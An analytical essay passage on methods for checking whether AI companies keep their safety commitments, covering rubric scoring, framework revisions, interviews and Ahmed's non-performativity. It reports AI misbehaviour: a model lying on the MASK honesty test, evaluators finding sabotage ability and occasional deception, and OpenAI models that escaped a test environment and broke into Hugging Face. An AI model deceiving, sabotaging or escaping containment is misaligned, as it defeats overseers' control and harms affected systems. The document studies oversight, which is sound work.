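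The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of them scored zero. Elsewhere in the preprint, the same average appears as 23%. The figures differ because Palantir, a data analytics company, has zero in the text and full marks in the charts, and adding up the points each way reproduces both averages. The three extra points for Palantir would also raise the overall average by 0.6 percentage points, which may be why the preprint has 53% and the published version 52%. The entry for Meta also seems to contain a mistake, because the reason given for its zero on restricting access to weights is a sentence about a different question. These errors are embarrassing, but it's a strength of the method that a reader can find them in an afternoon, which nobody could do with errors in an ethnographer's field notes.

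### Scoring one promise

One of the three questions on model weights concerns insider threats, meaning employees or contractors who might steal or leak the weights. In the pledge, the companies promised to establish "a robust insider threat detection program", with protection to match what they gave their most valuable trade secrets. Wang and colleagues gave these reasons for five of the scores:

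| Company | What the scorers found | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its safety framework indicates that an insider risk programme exists as part of a security standard | 1 |
| Meta | It stated an intention to detect insider threats, without evidence that it had begun | 0 |
| Nvidia | It provides related services to clients but does not clearly disclose using them itself | 0 |
| Microsoft | It describes no such programme for its Phi models or AI services | 0 |
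| Amazon | Nothing specific to its Nova models | 0 |

The distinction between Anthropic and Meta is sensible, because a plan is weaker evidence than a description of something already in place. But Anthropic earned its point for a passage in its own policy. The scorers did not establish that the programme worked, that it was "robust", or that it matched the protection of trade secrets. Microsoft and Amazon very probably watch for disloyal employees somewhere in their businesses, but they had published nothing about doing so for these models.

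A zero therefore means that the search found no adequate public evidence, as the researchers acknowledge. Most of the pledge did not require the companies to publish anything, and companies have good reasons to keep quiet about how they guard their weights. The 17% average measures what the companies disclosed and is compatible with both good and terrible security. A low score is much stronger evidence of failure on the promise to report publicly on models' capabilities and limits, where the companies averaged 64%, because they had promised disclosure itself.

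Companies could also earn points without doing anything. The promise with the highest average score, 92%, was to help users recognise AI-generated audio and images. The researchers gave all four points for it to companies whose models produce neither, including Anthropic. Apple, which does have such models, got no points for this promise and four points in total, the same number that a company with text-only models received by default. Among the eight companies whose models do produce audio or images, the average was 84%, still the highest for any of the eight promises.

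Document tracing could help show whether Meta acted on its stated intention about insider threats. A researcher could look for a later security policy, a job advertisement for an insider-risk analyst or a contract with a monitoring firm. Any of these would suggest that the company had followed through. If the researcher found nothing, it would still be unclear whether Meta had dropped the idea or carried it out in private.

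### Grading the promise itself

A company can also score well by promising very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by grading the promises themselves. The researchers worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how companies manage AI risks. They assessed the twelve safety frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit against 65 criteria. The criteria are adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process.

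The researchers scored each framework on each criterion from 0 to 100%, giving more credit for firm promises ("we will") than for discretionary ones ("we may consider"). Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. These scores are very low, but the researchers did not expect a young industry to match practices that other industries had developed over decades. A more useful benchmark is 54%, the score a company would get if it adopted the best provision already in any AI company's framework for every criterion.

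The scores on individual criteria are more informative than the totals. Ten of the twelve frameworks earned at least half marks for explaining how the company decides whether to develop or release a model. But no company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, and seven scored zero on internal audit. Only G42 had a dedicated management committee for AI risk. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third overall. The researchers disclosed this, and readers can check their reasons for each score.

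The grades cannot measure how good a provision is. A company earns credit for setting a danger threshold even if it is so high that no model would cross it before causing harm. The grades also do not measure whether the company follows its framework. Stelling and her colleagues give the example of xAI, which promised in its framework to share evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card, a document much like a system card.

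### When a company changes the words

Critics sometimes object that a fixed rubric cannot detect a company rewording its commitment. This is true if researchers compare the company's conduct with its current policy, because a weaker policy makes the company look better. A firm that breaks a 50% limit could raise the limit to 75% and pass the next inspection. Researchers avoid this problem if they use an external list of criteria and score both the old and new versions of the policy.

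Stelling and colleagues could do this because xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the study. In February 2025, xAI had committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards. By August, it said only that it "may" give vetted outsiders unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold partly as doubling the pace of AI research relative to 2020–2024. It replaced this with a substantial acceleration over "historical rates", which is harder to fail. It also added a provision letting it consider competitors' models when deciding whether an increase in risk was acceptable. The researchers lowered the scores for weakened provisions in both frameworks.

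So a rubric can detect rewording only where the change affects one of its criteria and somebody has kept the earlier text. It can't show why the company made the change. Stelling and her colleagues point out that a company might simplify its public policy while improving its internal practice, or might have learned that its first threshold made no sense. Without published reasons, outsiders have trouble telling an improvement from a retreat. A researcher tracing the documents would look for drafts, consultation responses and minutes showing who asked for "may" and why, but companies rarely publish these.

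A widely reported finding about weakened commitments also depended on comparing versions. In July 2026, NPR Illinois carried WBUR's radio item *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), which reported that leading companies had "quietly backed away" from some safety protocols. The study was the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For this edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026.

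Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. OpenAI has a C in the results table and a C+ in the text. The table is probably right, because OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 that a C+ represents, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reported a C.

The more important finding was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. Some of them had made a pause depend on what competitors did. The reviewers could establish this only by comparing newer frameworks with older ones, which is a small language genealogy. The grades alone would not have revealed it, since Anthropic still had the best safety framework grade of the nine, a B-, even though one reviewer wrote that its retreat had "undermined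 safety frameworks across the board". The radio item's "quietly" is also wrong for Anthropic, which published extensive reasons for dropping its promise of a unilateral pause, as Stelling and colleagues note.

This study is harder to repeat than the one on the White House pledge. Reviewers decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, and the Future of Life Institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so an outsider can read the evidence but can't recalculate the result. Some indicators have little to do with keeping promises, such as whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement against developing superintelligence or answered the institute's questionnaire. The institute also says it has to assume company reports are truthful.

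Different graders can reach different results from similar criteria. To grade safety frameworks, the institute used SaferAI's indicators but had its own panel do the scoring. The panel put Google DeepMind slightly ahead of Meta, whereas SaferAI had put Meta one percentage point ahead. Both companies had updated their frameworks between the two assessments, so the reversal may reflect a real change, but the gap is too small to read much into the order.

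One disclosure in the index shows a weakness in using published promises as the standard. OpenAI indicated that outsiders had finished testing a model only after a period of "broad internal use". A company can therefore keep a promise to test before public release while its own staff already rely on a model that outsiders have not finished testing. A scorer who checked only the release date would miss this internal use.

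### xAI and the 50% limit

The most direct check compares one rule with one release. The Midas Project, a campaign group, does this regularly and records alleged violations and changes to company policies on a public dashboard called Watchtower. Gallagher describes four of the group's cases in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Three allege that a release broke an existing rule, and the fourth, against Anthropic, concerns a policy the company rewrote. Because the group looks for violations, its list can't show how often companies comply. But its accusations rest on dates, scores and quoted clauses, and Gallagher includes the companies' replies.

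The case against xAI looks the simplest, because it involves a numerical threshold. MASK is a test of whether a model lies when given a reason to. According to Gallagher, the framework xAI published in August 2025 ruled out deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK. One week later, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%.

xAI replied that the limit did not apply because this was a coding model. Gallagher objects that the danger of losing control is arguably greater with a model that carries out tasks by itself. That is a good reason to want the rule to cover coding models, but it doesn't establish that the rule did cover them. The wording of the framework on the day of the release matters more. Gallagher mentions no exemption for coding models, and if there was none, xAI broke its rule as written.

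The limit may not have been a binding rule. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI's August framework 10% for its procedures for deciding whether to go ahead with a model, which they found vague. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that nothing in xAI's procedures linked crossing a threshold to a decision about release. If so, the 50% figure may have been closer to a target. xAI would then have missed a goal it had set a week earlier, which is still concerning but is different from breaking a binding rule.

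xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", but it must be the share of lies if it is just below the limit, as the article says. On the published figures, xAI complied. The score doesn't show whether xAI had made the model more honest in general, had trained it to do better on this particular test, or had been lucky.

Tracing the documents would help most with the exemption, because it could show whether xAI had made it part of the rule, in a policy or a model card, before releasing the coding model. If the exemption first appeared in a reply to critics, it looks more like an excuse. A researcher could also compare how xAI described its use of MASK for each model, since a change in the instructions might be enough to move a score from 51% to 49%. The documents would probably not reveal whether anyone at xAI thought about the limit before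 approving the first release.

### Google and the missing evaluation

On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model spends longer on a problem. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised in its safety framework, as Gallagher quotes it, new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any.

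A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had run further safety tests and that these supported the launch. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had run on this new model from the start, and that people used it for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor.

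The timing makes this plausible, but it is still an inference. Some of the higher score could have come from the extra time that Deep Think spends on a problem. The clause would still apply to Google, because it covers a large rise in performance whatever the cause. It is hard to see how more than doubling a score would not count as "material".

The accusation is weaker on publication. In the words Gallagher quotes, Google promised to evaluate the model, and it says it did. If its second reply is true, it may have kept this promise while telling the public very little. Its first reply would then be the bigger problem, because it implied that no new tests were necessary.

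A researcher following the documents would look for dates. The model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro might show when the tests were run and whether they covered Deep Think, and archived developer pages might show which model the service was using on 12 February. An internal launch approval that listed the new tests would settle most of the dispute. Without access to one, the researcher would have only a spokesperson's assurance that the tests existed, as the Midas Project did. Even a complete set of dates would not show whether a bad result could have stopped the launch.

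### OpenAI and an ambiguous safeguard

OpenAI's case is the hardest because the two sides disagree about what the company had promised. It published the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* on 5 February 2026, when it released the coding model. This was the first model it treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out its safety rules. OpenAI wasn't certain the model had reached that level but could not rule it out, and wrote that it was "activating the associated safeguards".

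The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had activated only some of the safeguards its framework required. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework also required protection against the model itself, in case it deceived its developers, sabotaged safety research or hid its abilities. The cyber safeguards in OpenAI's system card deal mainly with human attackers. They include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring conversations, and restricting accounts that seek dangerous help.

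OpenAI replied that its critics had misread the framework. It called the wording "ambiguous" and said the extra protection was needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI did not think the model had this ability, but admitted to Nolan that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on indirect tests and expert judgement. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

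The system card contains evidence for both sides. OpenAI reported that the model had completed 80% of its simulated network attacks, up from 53% for the previous coding model, and that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". This is some evidence against the claim that the model lacked long-range autonomy, although a model can improve without reaching the level that the safeguard requires. Irregular, an outside security company, tested whether the model could plan and carry out attacks in several stages, and the model solved none of the challenges.

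The disagreement matters because the missing safeguard addressed a real concern. Another outside evaluator, Apollo Research, told the model to sabotage AI research tasks and found it better at this than earlier models and human experts. Apollo also found that the model deceived people in its tests, but only rarely. These were short tasks in an artificial setting, so they do not show that the model would have sabotaged OpenAI's work.

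A judge or regulator could decide between the two readings, and a California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. The state attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating. An outside researcher scoring OpenAI would have to enter "undecided" to be accurate, but a yes-or-no rubric doesn't allow that answer, so either score will look more certain than it is.

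The dispute reopened in July 2026, after two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reports that the models apparently worked independently for days, which weakens any claim that they lacked long-range autonomy. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now. But these were newer models, so their behaviour doesn't prove that OpenAI had misjudged GPT-5.3-Codex in February.

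Critics also asked whether the models had reached "Critical", the framework's highest risk level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Johnston thought the models met the threshold on a plain reading, but conceded that the flaws they exploited might not have been severe enough. That doubt affects only the first criterion. The second would depend on whether Hugging Face was well defended and whether the attack was new. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold, but promised a technical report after its review.

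Tracing could show when OpenAI first interpreted the February rule the way it later defended. If system cards or internal guidance from 2025 had already tied the safeguard to long-range autonomy, the company's account would be much more credible. If the interpretation first appeared in the card for the model whose compliance depended on it, the critics' suspicion would be more plausible. A researcher could also check whether OpenAI rewrote the clause after the dispute.

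OpenAI says in the system card that its public account of the cyber safeguards summarises an internal Safeguards Report, which its Safety Advisory Group used when it judged the safeguards sufficient. That report is the obvious next source, but OpenAI has withheld parts of it because they could help attackers. Even the full report might contain only the group's conclusion. The group's members would know whether they discussed the disputed safeguard before the release and whether anyone read the rule differently.

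## The case for interviewing, surveying and watching people

Someone at OpenAI could probably settle much of the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex quickly. Researchers who prefer interviews and observation think such cases are typical. An organisation writes a policy knowing that regulators, customers, journalists and perhaps a court will read it. The policy is therefore good evidence of how the organisation wants to look, but much weaker evidence of what its staff do.

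People who ignore a document also rarely record that they did. If an engineer skips a checklist, or a manager verbally overrules the safety team, even a researcher with a complete archive may find no trace of it. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, a forum post, argues that many of the risks of AI development will be visible only to insiders. Nvidia, for one, sees value in asking them. It wrote in its safety framework, quoted by Stelling and colleagues, that formal evaluations provide numbers, while model reviews and interviews with engineers reveal "early warning signs of risks".

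### Ahmed's study of diversity policies

The idea of the non-performative comes from research on British universities. A law passed in 2000 required public bodies to promote racial equality, and universities had to begin by writing a race-equality policy. Ahmed (2006) asked what these policies did in *The Nonperformativity of Antiracism*. She interviewed staff responsible for diversity at ten universities, read the policies closely, and drew on her experience of university discussions and policy conferences. She had also helped write her own university's policy.

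The philosopher J. L. Austin used the word "performative" for an utterance that does what it names, as when a registrar pronounces a couple married. A performative can fail if the circumstances are wrong or the speaker is insincere. Ahmed goes further and argues that statements such as "we are committed to race equality" succeed for the institution because they do not bring about what they name. Such a statement, she says, makes the institution look as if it has already dealt with the problem, which reduces the pressure to do anything else.

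Her first example is her own policy, in which the team deliberately wrote about racism and inequality at the university. The Equality Challenge Unit, which reviewed such policies, praised it, and the vice-chancellor passed the praise on to staff as a sign that the university was doing well. This should worry anyone who grades safety frameworks, because a company could cite a high grade for its policy as proof that its models are safe.

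The interviews suggest how writing a policy can replace acting on it. Good policies take time and skill to write, and universities are full of people who write well. One practitioner, whose university had received an excellent rating for its policy, said "you end up doing the document rather than doing the doing". The reviewers who commended that policy later criticised the university for missing deadlines and failing to make the work part of its mainstream activities. Another practitioner said colleagues considered the matter finished once the policies were written. A personnel director doubted that audits would help, because administrators had learned to show auditors that they had followed a process.

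To call a broken promise a non-performative in Ahmed's sense, a researcher needs evidence that the statement itself helped people avoid the action. A university might fail to train its staff simply because it ran out of money. Public texts sometimes contain such evidence. In 2005 a newspaper reported that east Asian students at Royal Holloway, a college near London, were afraid of racist attacks and had no proper way to complain. A spokeswoman denied it, adding that the college prided itself on its pastoral care. More often the evidence is something a colleague said in a meeting, and a researcher will hear about it only by asking.

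The policies still had some use. One practitioner cited her university's statement when she had to challenge a colleague, reminding the colleague that they worked for an institution that had taken a public position. An AI safety researcher might similarly use a published promise to argue for delaying a release, even if the executives who signed it never intended to delay anything.

Ahmed calls her approach "an ethnography of texts" and says that researchers have to follow texts around to see how they move and where they get stuck. But she followed them mainly by talking to the people who used them.

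### The decision that stayed in the minutes

Ahmed (2016), in *How Not to Do Things with Words*, retells a story that shows why it helps to talk to people as well as read documents. A university required three people on every panel to have had diversity training, and its equality committee decided that all internal members should have it. The head of human resources thought the university could not afford this, and the proposal went to the university's governing council with the change removed. An external member of the committee noticed that the minutes were wrong and objected furiously. The council then decided that everyone should be trained.

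Afterwards, people in meetings kept saying that three was enough. When the practitioner who told the story offered to show them the Council's minutes, they looked at her as if she were being stupid. She said, "To be honest sometimes you just give up."

A researcher with only the Council's minutes would code this as uptake, because a later decision clearly adopts the commitment. The researcher would be applying the definition correctly but seriously misunderstanding what happened. The documents could still add to the interview, because the practitioner dates the episode only to her early days at the university, while the committee's minutes and the papers for the Council would show exactly which words someone removed and when.

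It is also one person's story, and Ahmed does not give the human resources director's side. Her interviewees' jobs brought them into constant conflict with their institutions, so they saw many failures and had reason for resentment. Ahmed says she first used the word "non-performativity" at a workshop in 2002, before she began the interviews. She used the interviews to develop and illustrate the idea, but it did not come from them, and she did not design the study to test it.

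Ahmed's 2012 book *On Being Included* draws on 21 interviews in Britain and Australia. In a review of the same title, Ramsay objects that Ahmed doesn't define racism, leaves students out almost entirely and blurs the differences between academics and other staff. Neither the article nor the book's interviews can establish what share of diversity policies are non-performative.

The universities wrote their policies because a law required them to, which may have encouraged them to treat the document as the goal, whereas AI companies wrote the first safety frameworks voluntarily. Now that California requires large developers to publish a framework, Ahmed's warning may apply to AI companies more than it did.

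### Risk scores at the bottom of the pile

Angèle Christin, a communication scholar at Stanford, relied more on watching people at work. In *Algorithms in practice* (2017), she compared how journalists and courts use algorithms, because most of the debate had focused on the algorithms themselves. She observed five newsrooms in Paris and New York between 2011 and 2015, then studied three criminal courts in the United States and one in France. She also interviewed reporters, editors, judges, defence lawyers and probation officers, according to Stanford News' *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice* (2017).

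Many of the courts had tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend or fail to appear in court. Earlier researchers had examined the predictions for racial bias, but Christin wanted to know what happened to risk scores in the courtroom. Data & Society's *A Guide to Investigating the Datafied State Through Documents* describes what she saw in a southern US county she calls Marcy County. The scores were near the bottom of the huge pile of papers a judge receives about a case, and often nobody mentioned them during the proceedings.

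Christin found much the same in the newsrooms. Editors had software installed on every computer to show writers how many people were reading their stories. Some writers avoided it, and one told her that looking at the numbers was stressful. Managers liked to describe their organisations as data-driven.

In Marcy County, the document reached the right person. A researcher who checked the case files would have found the score and might reasonably have concluded that the judge had considered it. The same could happen with a red-team report attached to a release form. Somebody uploaded it, but the manager who approved the release may never have opened it.

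Interviews can also correct an obvious but wrong explanation. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that judges in Pennsylvania overwhelmingly ignored the recommendations of a similar tool. The study attributes this to how the courts were organised. Counties had different customs for the reports that judges receive before sentencing, officials had altered the tool after years of resistance, and information about it was poorly communicated to judges. Distrust of algorithms is the more obvious explanation, but even strong supporters of risk assessment criticised this tool.

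A judge who doesn't mention a score in court may still have read it beforehand and used it. Elsewhere, in felony sentencing, higher scores did lead to longer sentences, although judges seemed to use the scores less over time. A statistical analysis of many sentences can detect an influence that an observer would miss. Christin's approach would also be hard to copy at AI companies, because they decide on releases in private, whereas criminal courts generally sit in public.

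### How AI staff use their own documentation

The evidence from people who build AI systems is similar. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) reviewed 37 proposals for documenting AI data, models, systems or methods, and 22 empirical studies of how documentation works in practice. Eight of the studies were part of the proposals themselves. Winecoff and Bogen worked at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy organisation.

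Practitioners in these studies often glanced at a document and then asked a colleague. User-experience staff preferred talking with data scientists over relying on what the data scientists had written. A system card or internal test report might therefore have a large effect by starting a conversation, even if nobody cites it afterwards. A researcher counting citations would underestimate that effect.

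The people who write the documents are often in a hurry. Employers tend to reward them for building products, so some writers copy text from another system's documentation or leave questions blank. They also forget details they did not record at the time. Reconstructing those details later is slow and unreliable, so a neat account of a model's development may be partly guesswork from months afterwards.

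Even a document that people read carefully may change little. In one study, practitioners who had documentation for a dataset were more likely to raise ethical concerns without prompting, though those without it often recognised similar concerns when the researcher asked. Both groups had trouble turning the concerns into a plan. In an ethnography, staff who had thought about data labelling knew that racial identity was complicated, but their organisation still used fixed, mutually exclusive categories because of business demands. Somebody reading the finished labels could easily have mistaken the organisation's choice for the staff's opinion.

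Some of this evidence came from documents. Researchers who read public model cards found that fewer than 30% contained evaluation results, a figure that interviews would not have produced. Winecoff and Bogen found little direct evidence that documentation improves governance, and they acknowledge that other researchers might have chosen different studies or interpreted them differently. Most of the studies concern ordinary datasets and models, so they are only indirect evidence about safety frameworks at leading AI companies.

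### Asking people at AI companies

No one appears to have published an interview study or survey asking staff at several AI companies whether a particular safety commitment changed a particular decision. A few recent studies are similar enough to show what such research could find.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers about whether AI will take over AI research. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven participants worked at leading AI companies and four had previously. Twenty of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. Participants from the companies reported regular internal discussions about it, and one was impressed that leaders raised the worries themselves and encouraged staff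 to think about them. A published policy would be much weaker evidence of this, because any company can write that it encourages open discussion.

The sample is small and far from random. The researchers invited 182 people, and only about 14% took part. Ten of the participants came through professional contacts or recommendations. Participants could skip questions and review their quotations before publication. These conditions were sensible, but they let participants remove their most revealing remarks.

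The numbers also depend on how the researchers classified the answers, because spoken answers need as much interpretation as policy clauses. In their summary, Field and colleagues report that 17 of the 25 interviewees expected companies to increasingly keep AI systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. But in the results, half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected this, and several others gave mixed answers. The researchers may have defined the question differently for the two counts.

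In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and conducted 17 interviews to find out why the field does so little research with human participants. About 71% of those surveyed worked in universities, and only one of the 17 interviewees worked in industry, so the study contains little about company staff. But it shows well what each method can contribute.

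In the survey, participants rated possible barriers from 0 to 4. Lack of time ranked first, with an average of 2.6, and career damage was near the bottom, at 0.93. But in an interview, a researcher in a highly theoretical group said she avoided human studies because colleagues would think she was doing "'woman' research". The survey showed that most respondents did not see career damage as a major obstacle, but it could not have shown why it was so serious for her, because she could only have ticked a number.

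Bo and her colleagues also found that interviews and fieldwork are expensive. One participant could not run a human study estimated to cost $300,000 after losing a grant, while another put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000. The expense may partly explain why nobody has spent a year following one safety promise through four institutions.

Shorter questionnaires take less time but are easier to misinterpret. For *Levers of Power in the Field of AI*, Mackenzie, Punj and colleagues (2025) sent a written questionnaire that took about 15 minutes to twelve decision makers in government, business, universities and civil society, and also examined their professional work. The researchers call the project an ethnography, although they did not observe anyone at work for long.

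They asked useful questions that a policy document would not answer, such as whether respondents could have an informal coffee with a superior who could make major changes. They also found that people did not always reason as their sector would suggest. An executive at a technology company described making some choices for the social good, while an academic thought about cost-effectiveness. On this evidence, someone trying to get a safety commitment adopted may need to know the particular official as well as the formal procedure.

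Almost all respondents said that stakeholders could contact them, but the researchers considered most of them inaccessible to the general public. One respondent, a public servant working on AI policy, declined most questions for "ethical, political, safety, and security reasons" but claimed to be accessible to the public. Perhaps the respondent had a formal contact address in mind, but it's hard to tell without a follow-up conversation or some observation.

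The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is running a larger survey of company staff. It invited employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to answer questions anonymously about how their companies manage risk and how people raise concerns. AIWI has promised a report but will not rank the companies.

The AI Safety Index questionnaire goes to companies, not individual employees. For the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute included 16 questions on whistleblowing policies and nine on safety practices, frameworks and teams. An earlier version, in the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), asked whether a company's policy explicitly protected people who report concerns in good faith. All four recorded answers to this yes-or-no question were "yes". These answers are useful information about the policies, but an employee deciding whether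 to report a concern would want to know what happened to the last person who did.

### What people forget or keep to themselves

People who prefer documents can reasonably reply that memory is unreliable, especially about the order of events, and that most employees have some reason to defend their company or themselves. If, after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex became public, a researcher had interviewed the people who approved the model, they would have known which account helped OpenAI, and a lawyer might have told them not to discuss it. Notes taken at the approval meeting would be much better evidence than anyone's recollection six months later.

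Confidentiality can also prevent people from speaking at all. The Information reported that until 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements to keep equity they had already earned. According to the same article, when AIWI asked AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, one unnamed company sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

Employees who speak out take considerable personal risks. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) examined whistleblowers in a range of industries and found that speaking out had harmed the careers of between 43% and 57% of them. Only 13% had reported anonymously. The researchers drew the cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, so quiet complaints that ended well are probably missing. Still, an employee who reads those figures might decide not to answer a researcher's email.

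Some insiders do talk. AIWI counted sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which people inside AI companies anonymously raised safety concerns through journalists, and Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic has published an inside account under his own name. But researchers hear mostly from people who are unusually worried, are unusually loyal or have left their company. A researcher who interviews ten of them may understand those ten well and still not know whether their views are typical of employees.

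Surveys can reach more staff, if enough of them reply and the sample isn't badly skewed. But the researcher has to choose the categories before knowing what matters. If 60% of employees agreed that their company's safety framework "influences" releases, some might mean that it had stopped a release and others that somebody mentions it in meetings. The answers would also describe attitudes in a single month, and Field and colleagues call their interviews a snapshot for the same reason. A company can rewrite its framework before the results appear.

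Neither method is good at recovering a deleted clause or the order of drafts. An employee may remember that "legal softened it" without knowing whether "will" became "may" before or after a competitor released a model.

Observation avoids some of these problems, because the researcher sees events as they happen instead of relying on people's memories. But a fieldworker can be in only one place at a time, and people may be more careful when they are being watched. Researchers have done fieldwork on European AI standards, but AI companies would have to let an ethnographer in and could set conditions on publication. Outside evaluators who work within a company for a time are perhaps the closest equivalent. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that evaluators' agreements include exceptions to confidentiality and protection from retaliation, so that evaluators can report serious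 safety risks to the authorities. It adds that it may be hard to persuade companies to accept reporting to outside bodies while such assessments remain voluntary.

An interviewer can learn more from people by bringing the documents along. Showing someone two versions of a clause and asking who changed the verb, or asking when they last opened the framework and what they did next, works better than asking "Do you take the framework seriously?", which is easy to answer with a polite yes. Asking a safety researcher, a product manager and a lawyer about the same occasion makes it harder for one self-serving account to go unchallenged.

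The table compares what each method can establish about a commitment when a researcher uses it alone.

| Method | Wording | Sequence | Motive | Use | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document tracing | Exact, for every version found | Strong if the texts have reliable dates | Weak, unless drafts, letters or minutes give reasons | Citations and sign-offs, but rarely whether anyone read the text | Only with a defined sample |
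| Checking conduct against published promises | Exact, for the clauses checked | Limited, unless the researcher compares versions | Very little | Conduct with public evidence | Good for what companies disclose |
| Interviews | Usually a paraphrase | Approximate | Good for stated reasons, which may be self-serving | Good for particular occasions that people remember and can discuss | Weak |
| Surveys | Very little | Very little, unless repeated | Mostly the reasons listed in the questions | What people say they do | Good, if the sample is representative |
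| Participant observation | Texts that people use in front of the researcher | Strong for events witnessed | Good, because the researcher can compare words with actions | Strongest, but only in the setting observed | Weak beyond that setting |

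## Whether a commitment keeps its force when it passes from company policy into law

Few safety commitments could cost an AI company more than a promise to stop work, or to hold back a model, when the necessary safeguards are not ready. Anthropic made that promise in September 2023. Since then California, New York and the European Union have adopted rules on the same subject, and Anthropic has revised its policy eight times. A researcher can code the clause in each text under the same five headings used in the invented Larkfield example. The clause is famous and its history was well known by 2026, so it is a poor guide to how the average commitment fares.

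### The promise to pause, 2023 to 2025

The first version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, set out AI safety levels (ASLs) modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels. More capable models required stronger protections. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

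The promise had a clear actor, verb and condition, and it did not depend on what competitors did. It was weaker on proof and consequence, because Anthropic ran the tests and judged the results itself, and nobody could penalise it for breaking the promise.

Later versions kept the promise but changed the rules around it. The changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the October 2024 rewrite as maintaining the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. But the rewrite also turned one of the triggers for the higher safety standard, a model's ability to replicate and adapt on its own, into a "checkpoint". Reaching it would lead to more testing and faster preparation, but would no longer trigger the higher standard automatically. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its third level, ASL-3, which no longer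 had to stop sophisticated insiders. The company reasoned that the danger at this level came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak, a trick for getting round the safeguards, was a likelier cause than theft. Later that month it released Claude Opus 4 under the narrower standard.

Both changes may have been sensible, but they made a pause less likely. Anthropic had to stop only if it reached a threshold without the required safeguards, and it could redefine both the threshold and the safeguards. A researcher who followed only the sentence about pausing would have missed these changes.

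By then the clause also allowed temporary measures. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model that was far enough below the thresholds or had the ASL-3 safeguards in place. If a model needed those safeguards and Anthropic could not implement them immediately, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and it would decide for itself what was acceptable.

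Anthropic published a good deal about these revisions, though not always prominently. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in 2025 that the company may have abandoned an early promise about ASL-4, the next level up. The web page listing the policy's versions did not highlight the change, but a redline (a marked-up copy) linked from that page discussed it. On the same web page, Anthropic (2026) admits that in the policy's first year it finished one round of tests three days late and ran some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work.

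### How California made company frameworks enforceable

California's first bill on these models, SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes his veto message in an analysis of the next bill. In the message, Newsom agreed that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable", but objected to a solution without an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. He then convened a group of academics and industry experts to recommend a policy.

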